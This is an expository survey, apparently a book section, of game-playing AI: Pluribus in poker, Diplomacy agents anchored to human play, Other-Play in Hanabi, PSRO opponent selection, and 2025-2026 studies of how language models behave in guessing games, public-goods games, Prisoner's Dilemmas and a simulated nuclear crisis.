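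Pluribus played professionals in two experiments. In the first, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. After a correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In the second, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus, which could not collude. Two professionals played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand across all 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

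The margins are large by professional standards, but the first is only about two standard errors from zero. The results show that self-play can produce excellent strategies without an equilibrium guarantee. They may not carry over to other games with many players, because poker players have little to gain from finding an ally. The rules forbid collusion, and most players fold early, so many hands become contests between two people.

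The size of the game is another obstacle. Xie and colleagues' bidding agents learn from equilibria that a solver computes at every turn. With four agents and 16 possible bids each, the solver needs every agent's payoff for 65,536 combinations of bids. They therefore also tried splitting the game into six two-player games and averaging the solutions, which was much faster, but the average may not be an equilibrium of the original four-player game.

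### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies on a map of Europe and can rarely advance without another player's support. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they intend to help.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and co-workers trained a Diplomacy agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, a single DORA did poorly among six agents that had learned from human games, although it did very well among copies of itself. Bakhtin and co-workers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria. DORA had learned one that people don't use, and training it for longer would not have helped it identify the one they use.

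The remedy was to tie the agent to human behaviour. Let τ(a) be the probability that a model trained on human games gives to action a, and u(a) the action's estimated value. The agent chooses with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp[u(a)/λ],

where a larger λ keeps it closer to the human model. Suppose people choose X 80% of the time and Y 20%, but Y is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1 the agent chooses Y about 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.02 about 97%. DeepNash also pays a penalty for leaving a reference strategy, but its reference moves until it no longer matters. In Diplomacy the reference has to stay where it is, because it carries the information about which conventions the other players follow.

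Diplodocus, from 2022, used this formula in both training and play. Two versions entered a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people and ranked first and third by Elo rating. Cicero, which Meta released the same year, added a language model so that it could negotiate. It played 40 anonymous games in an online league and averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Both programs predicted what people would do and looked for good replies that people would still understand, instead of treating the other players as equilibrium players.

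### Partners who have never met

Diplomacy mixes conflict and cooperation, but the same failure occurs when the players' interests are identical. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other limited hints, and share a score of at most 25. Ataraxos averages 24.65 in two-player games, but only when its partner is a copy of itself. Copies share every private convention, such as what a hint about a red card implies about another card.

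In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and co-workers measured how well agents played with partners they had not trained with. Pairs that had trained together using a leading method scored about 24.0, but pairs drawn from separate training runs of the same method averaged 2.5. Each original pair may nevertheless have been very close to an equilibrium.

Their solution, Other-Play, trains an agent to do well with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, but two separately trained agents will agree only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Only arbitrary labels distinguish those nine levers, so an Other-Play agent cannot rely on any one of them. It chooses the tenth and gets 0.9 with any partner that reasons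 the same way.

In Hanabi, the interchangeable labels are the colours. Other-Play, which shuffles them during training, raised the score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged. When agents also learned to predict facts about their own cards, the score between separately trained agents reached 22.1. The prediction task without Other-Play gave 17.7, so shuffling colours accounts for only part of the improvement. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it cannot help agents agree on conventions unrelated to symmetry.

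People bring their own conventions to a game. In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to stay out of each other's way. Micah Carroll and co-workers found in 2019 that agents trained by self-play worked well with themselves but much worse with people, while agents trained with a model of human players did better with people. In 2021 DJ Strouse and co-workers avoided the need for human data by training an agent with many different partners, including unskilled early versions of each. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained by self-play, and preferred it.

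### Using an equilibrium to choose opponents

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and co-workers introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that gives designers a way to choose training partners from a collection of trained policies. In each cycle, the designer measures how every policy does against every other, uses the resulting table to choose a mixture of opponents, trains a new policy to do well against that mixture, and adds it to the collection.

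The mixture can be a Nash equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with rock gains paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next policy added is scissors. With all three in the collection, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, no new policy can beat it, and the process stops. Other mixtures produce familiar methods. Training against only the newest policy is repeated best response, which would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Giving all past policies equal weight resembles fictitious play.

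Here equilibrium is a tool for finding demanding opponents, and the designer can decide separately what to deploy. The equilibrium mixture is a sensible choice for a zero-sum game against unknown opponents, since the newest policy alone may be as easy to beat as a player who always picks scissors. A designer who expects a known group of opponents can use the collection of policies for practice, then train a final policy against that group. Using an equilibrium is harder in many-player games, because the payoff table may have several and the designer has to choose one.

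### Language models as players

Language models are usually not trained for the specific game they play in a study, so their play reflects their general training. Studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore describe how particular model versions behave under the instructions they were given, and newer versions may behave differently.

In 2025, Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, versions of Nagel's guessing game. Most chose lower numbers than people do, which put them nearer the equilibrium. They also adjusted to descriptions of their opponents, but tended to overestimate how much people reason, so they guessed too low to win. In a two-player version, the lower number always wins, so guessing 0 is never a mistake, but the models failed to recognise this.

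In another 2025 paper, Jingru Jia and co-workers compared 22 models and found the strongest strategic reasoning in o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were not always better, and instructions to reason step by step helped only some models. Alessio Buscemi and co-workers found that results also depended on the language of the prompt and the personality the prompt assigned to the model.

More reasoning can lower everyone's payoff. In a 2025 study, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models choose whether to keep their points or contribute them to a pool that would be doubled and shared equally. Keeping the points is each player's best response, although the group does best if everyone contributes. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed only 20% of the time. Judged by convergence to equilibrium, o1 was the better player, but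 a group of o1s would have earned much less than a group of GPT-4os.

Akata and co-workers also found in their 2025 experiments that GPT-4 never cooperated again in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma after a single defection. This amounts to grim trigger, a strategy that does badly with a partner who makes one mistake. In repeated-game tournaments that Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran the same year, models from different companies had recognisably different styles. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive.

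The expected length of a game can also change a model's behaviour. In early 2026 Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2 was restrained when the crisis had no fixed end and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This resembles defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. But the simulation had no payoff table from which to calculate an equilibrium, so the result does not show that GPT-5.2 was playing one.
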